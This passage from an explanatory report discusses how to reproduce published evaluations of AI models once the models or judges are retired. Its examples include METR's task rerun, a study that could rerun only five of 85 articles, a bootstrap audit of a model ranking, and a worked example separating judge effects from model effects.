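4. Rerun the test with the nearest available components, changing one at a time.
5. Report which claim the work tested and which components differed from the original.

The fourth step is the hardest because an old and a new component have to be available together. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, managed this when it changed both its tasks and its testing software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each with both the old and the new software. On the new tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the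 old software and 119 with the new. METR concluded that the software change explained only a small share of the changes in its estimates. It couldn't make the same comparison for two models, including o1-preview, because OpenAI withdrew them when METR had run them on the new tasks with only the old software.

Sprigler and colleagues separated causes in a similar way when they repeated MentalBench, a test of mental health support. With the original judge, GPT-4o, and the original models, their scores were almost identical to the published ones. When they kept the judge but replaced some of the graded models with newer versions, some scores moved by more than a point.

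If nobody kept the old answers and both the judge and the model have changed, a reviewer has only the old and new totals and can't tell how much of the difference came from each change.

### How 85 articles became five reruns

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published research on a larger scale. Of the 85 articles they examined, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to have complete materials, and the researchers could run only five.

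They ran four of the five studies 30 times each, for $30 to $40 per study. The fifth cost about $30 per run, so they repeated only part of it, 15 times. All the runs together cost less than $600, so cost was not the reason they could not run the other 13 studies.

The researchers used a version of the Bayesian bootstrap to decide whether an old score was plausible. Suppose 30 new runs each produce a score. The method gives each score a random weight and finds the percentiles of the weighted scores, such as the value below which 2.5% of the weight lies. It does this 10,000 times with different weights and averages each percentile. The researchers call the reproduction likely if the published score lies between the average 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and unlikely otherwise.

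The table gives one example score from each study, with the overall verdict.

| What the study tested | Published score | Middle 95% of new runs | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code into other languages | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarizing Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced; 5 of 26 scores within range |
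| Finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced; two-thirds of scores within range |
| Extracting structure from Mac computer logs | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Partly reproduced; 25 of 32 scores within range |

The criterion is harder to meet when a system's results vary less between runs. The log score missed its range by only 0.015, but it failed because the new runs barely varied. The security score passed, but almost any score between 53% and 81% would have passed too. A reviewer should therefore report the size of the gap as well as whether the old score falls within the range.

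The failures also don't show that the original scores were wrong. In four of the five studies, the researchers had to choose a model version themselves, either because the original authors hadn't named one or because the named version wasn't in the released code. In the translation study, the best of the 15 new runs reached only 56%, so ordinary variation can't explain the fall from 79.9%. The drop could have come from the model version, the rebuilt software or a mistake in the original, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

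The new runs reproduced neither the numbers nor the conclusion of the code summarization study. The study had proposed a way of adding information to prompts and reported that it beat a simpler method. In the new runs, it was still slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP. Some trends held in the study of text-search patterns, such as higher scores with ten attempts than with one. That is weak support for the original results, because a model can hardly do worse with ten attempts than with one.

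For comparison, Snelleman and colleagues cite an attempt by Gundersen and others to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies, with an average success rate of 50%. Five studies are too few to show that research using hosted models is less reproducible.

### Missing files and retired models

Angermeir and colleagues listed the obstacles they met in the 18 studies. Some studies had several.

| Obstacle | Studies affected |
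|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Problems with versions of other software | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that couldn't run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| A withdrawn outside interface | 1 |

Retired models affected five studies. Two of these were among the five that the researchers could still partly run with other models. The other three were among the 13 that they couldn't run at all, but two of those three also had faults in their code, so only one study failed purely because outside services had gone. The remaining ten of the 13 failed solely because of what their authors had released or left out.

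These counts probably understate the damage from retirement, because a program with a missing file may crash before it sends a request to any model. Retirement also prevents most of the researchers' reruns from being repeated, even though their materials are public. They used `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` as substitutes, and *Deprecation notice* lists both among the October 2026 shutdowns.

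Badges poorly predicted which studies would run. ACM gives its "reusable" badge to materials that reviewers have found complete, documented and runnable. The researchers' counts for the two conferences add up to 15 papers with this badge, although they report 16 in the text. About a year later, four of these papers had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work and one had inadequate instructions. Most of the materials hadn't changed since 2024, so the missing files were probably already missing when reviewers approved the materials.

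The badge didn't predict the results either. Three of the five studies that ran had it, including the translation study with the largest gap. Reviewers award this badge for the quality of the materials, so a study can earn it even if nobody can obtain its reported score again.

Angermeir and colleagues wanted to know whether the published materials were enough, so they didn't ask the original authors for help. Someone who only wants to check a claim should ask, since a missing script may still be on an author's computer.

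### A ranking with too little evidence behind it

A result can also fail to reproduce because the original evidence for it was weak. Sarkar found this by auditing his own study, described earlier, which ranked eight models by the average overlap between their answers to identical requests.

To test the ranking, Sarkar drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then scored every model on that set and ranked them again. He did this 10,000 times and counted how often each model kept its published position in the 9,583 runs that gave a usable ranking.

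| Position | Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4 | Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss 20B | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss 120B | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

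Only the rankings at the bottom of the table are reliable. The top model ranked first because of three prompts, and Ministral, in fourth place, kept its position in about a quarter of the samples. If a second team had tested the same eight unchanged models on similar prompts, it would probably have found Ministral in a different position, such as third or fifth, and this would have looked like a failed reproduction.

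Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions in the study, and only the one about the last-placed model remained strongly supported. Some of the others failed because of choices in the analysis. For example, the study measured how many runs a model needs before its average settles. Its test compared the average so far with the average of all the runs, so every model passed by the final run. The instructions described the permitted difference as a percentage, but the program used a fixed amount. Under one reading, 80 of 98 cases settled before the last run, and under the other only 50 did.

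The study's measure of consistency was also a poor substitute for accuracy. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than Ministral 3 8B, but it found 84% of the marked items in the prompts, while Ministral found 94%.

Sarkar found all these problems without new measurements, which was fortunate because four of the eight models had become unavailable on the endpoint within ten weeks. These included the top two, so nobody can use that endpoint to determine which of the two was more consistent.

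A reviewer should therefore resample the stored results before paying for a rerun. If dropping a few questions changes the old ranking, a different ranking in the rerun needs no explanation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) applies a similar idea to repeated studies, counting two studies as agreeing if every statistically significant difference in the first points the same way in the second. Two models that were nearly tied in the first study can therefore swap places in the second, and the studies still agree.

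### The invented test, one component at a time

In the bridging run, the old judge passed 120 of the team's 200 stored answers. Suppose the team froze its web pages and then published that score of 60%. Two years later, the provider has retired both the model and the judge, and a reviewer wants to know whether the result still holds.

The frozen pages still support all 200 reference answers, so the reviewer keeps every question. The stored grades add up to 120 passes, which confirms the published calculation. The reviewer next has the new judge grade the old answers, then reruns the agent with a successor model, using the same questions, frozen pages and search program.

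| Answers from | Judge | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old | 120 | 60% |
| Old model | New | 108 | 54% |
| Successor model | New | 104 | 52% |

The score has fallen by eight points in total. Six of them come from the judge, because it graded exactly the same answers. The other two separate the old model from its successor, with the same judge grading both. If the reviewer treats the two runs as independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is

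1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.098

or about ten points either way. The successor could plausibly be 12 points worse than the old model or eight points better, so the two-point fall shows nothing about which is better. It doesn't show that they are equally good either.

Comparing the runs question by question would narrow the range. If 22 questions went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, the margin of error would be about six points, still too wide to tell the models apart. To learn more, the reviewer would need more questions or several runs of the successor, but could not run the old model again.

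The team's other conclusion, that search helps the agent, has better support. Suppose the team also kept the old model's answers without search, and the new judge passes 36% of them, which means search added 18 points. Search raises the successor's score by 14 points, from 38% to 52%.

Breuer, Ferro and colleagues (2020), in *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments*, compare such gains with an effect ratio:

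gain in the repeat ÷ gain in the original = 14 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.78

A ratio of 1 means the repeat found the same average gain, and a ratio of zero or less means the gain has disappeared or reversed. The successor's 14-point gain has a margin of about ten points, so it is very likely real. The reviewer can say that search also helps the successor, but both gains are too uncertain to say that search helps the successor less than it helped the old model.

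### What each outcome allows a reviewer to say

| Outcome | What the reviewer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Same number, within a tolerance set beforehand | The agent performs at about the published level under the new conditions | Whether two changes cancelled each other out |
| Same ranking | The clear differences between the models still hold | The models' exact scores, and the order of models that were nearly tied |
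| Same direction of effect | The general claim, such as "Search helps", also holds with the new components | The size of the effect |
| No verdict | The repeat was too different or too small to test the claim | Whether the claim is true |

Exact matches are rare even when researchers can control more of the conditions. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a survey of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores in language processing, in which the two scores matched exactly in only 14% of pairs. It argues for measuring how close two scores are, because otherwise a repeat that misses by 0.1 points and one that misses by 20 would both count as failures.

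A stricter match generally implies the looser ones. As Breuer and colleagues explain for search engines, two runs that return identical lists of documents must also have identical scores and effects. The reverse isn't true, because two agents can each answer 104 of 200 questions correctly but have far fewer than 104 correct answers in common. A reviewer who gets the same total therefore can't claim to have reproduced the individual answers.

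Different kinds of results need different measures of reproducibility. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) measures the spread between single scores, the correlation between sets of scores, and the share of the original findings that the repeat evaluation confirms. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 measures from many fields and found that each suits a different question.

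A popular measure of replication success, whether both studies reach the same conclusion about statistical significance, is particularly misleading for small tests. Heyard and colleagues cite a review of 50 psychology replications, 44 of which used this measure. Suppose search raises an agent's score from 40% to 50%. With 200 questions in each condition, treated as independent samples, a test would find a significant difference only about half the time. Two properly run tests would therefore often disagree about significance, even though the effect was the same in both.

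Reviewers should keep "no verdict" separate from "not reproduced". *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an AI judge that grades attempts to reproduce published findings. The judge saves the numbers it extracts, so researchers can apply a different threshold later without calling it again. But it marks non-numerical claims as not reproduced when the conclusion is unclear. This is a cautious way to award credit, but the resulting failure rate overstates the share of findings that were wrong.

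Even a clearly lower score doesn't necessarily mean the original work was flawed. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that researchers can rarely recreate the exact conditions, and that repeats of the same study may give very different results.

### Whether results about retired models still matter

Some people would ask why anyone should repeat an evaluation of a model that nobody can use. The question is becoming more pressing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a hosted model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Someone choosing a model today has little use for a careful check of one that was retired last year, and the money would be better spent testing current models.

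Angermeir and colleagues argue that we can't assume that newer models will at least match an old score, because the translation study and parts of the code summarization study gave lower scores in their reruns. They also argue that if findings stop holding after a year, the field should question how it does research, since doctoral projects and later studies build on those findings.

Old scores matter most when someone uses them to measure progress. When METR revised its tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Forecasts of AI progress can therefore depend on the accuracy of old models' scores. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. OpenAI has since shut down both versions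 of GPT-4, so METR may have to keep their existing estimates if it changes its tasks again.

Safety claims can depend on old scores in the same way. A developer might say that its new model needs no extra safeguards because it scores no higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous biology questions. If a lenient judge inflated the predecessor's score, the new model could be more dangerous than the old one and still pass, even after the old one has been retired.

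Researchers also still cite and build on results from retired models. Wolfrath and colleagues found 2,466 biomedical papers that named GPT-4 in their abstracts. Many readers of those papers will care less about GPT-4 than about whether a language model can do a particular medical job. Other researchers reuse old scores directly. The UDDIA paper, for example, reused its competitors' toxicity scores.

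Repeating an old evaluation in full makes sense only when a current decision or claim depends on it, and the steps that take less work are often enough. If the team in the invented test wants to announce in 2028 that its agent has improved from 60% to 75%, it can regrade the old answers with the 2028 judge and compare the new agent's score with the result. It doesn't need the retired model for this.
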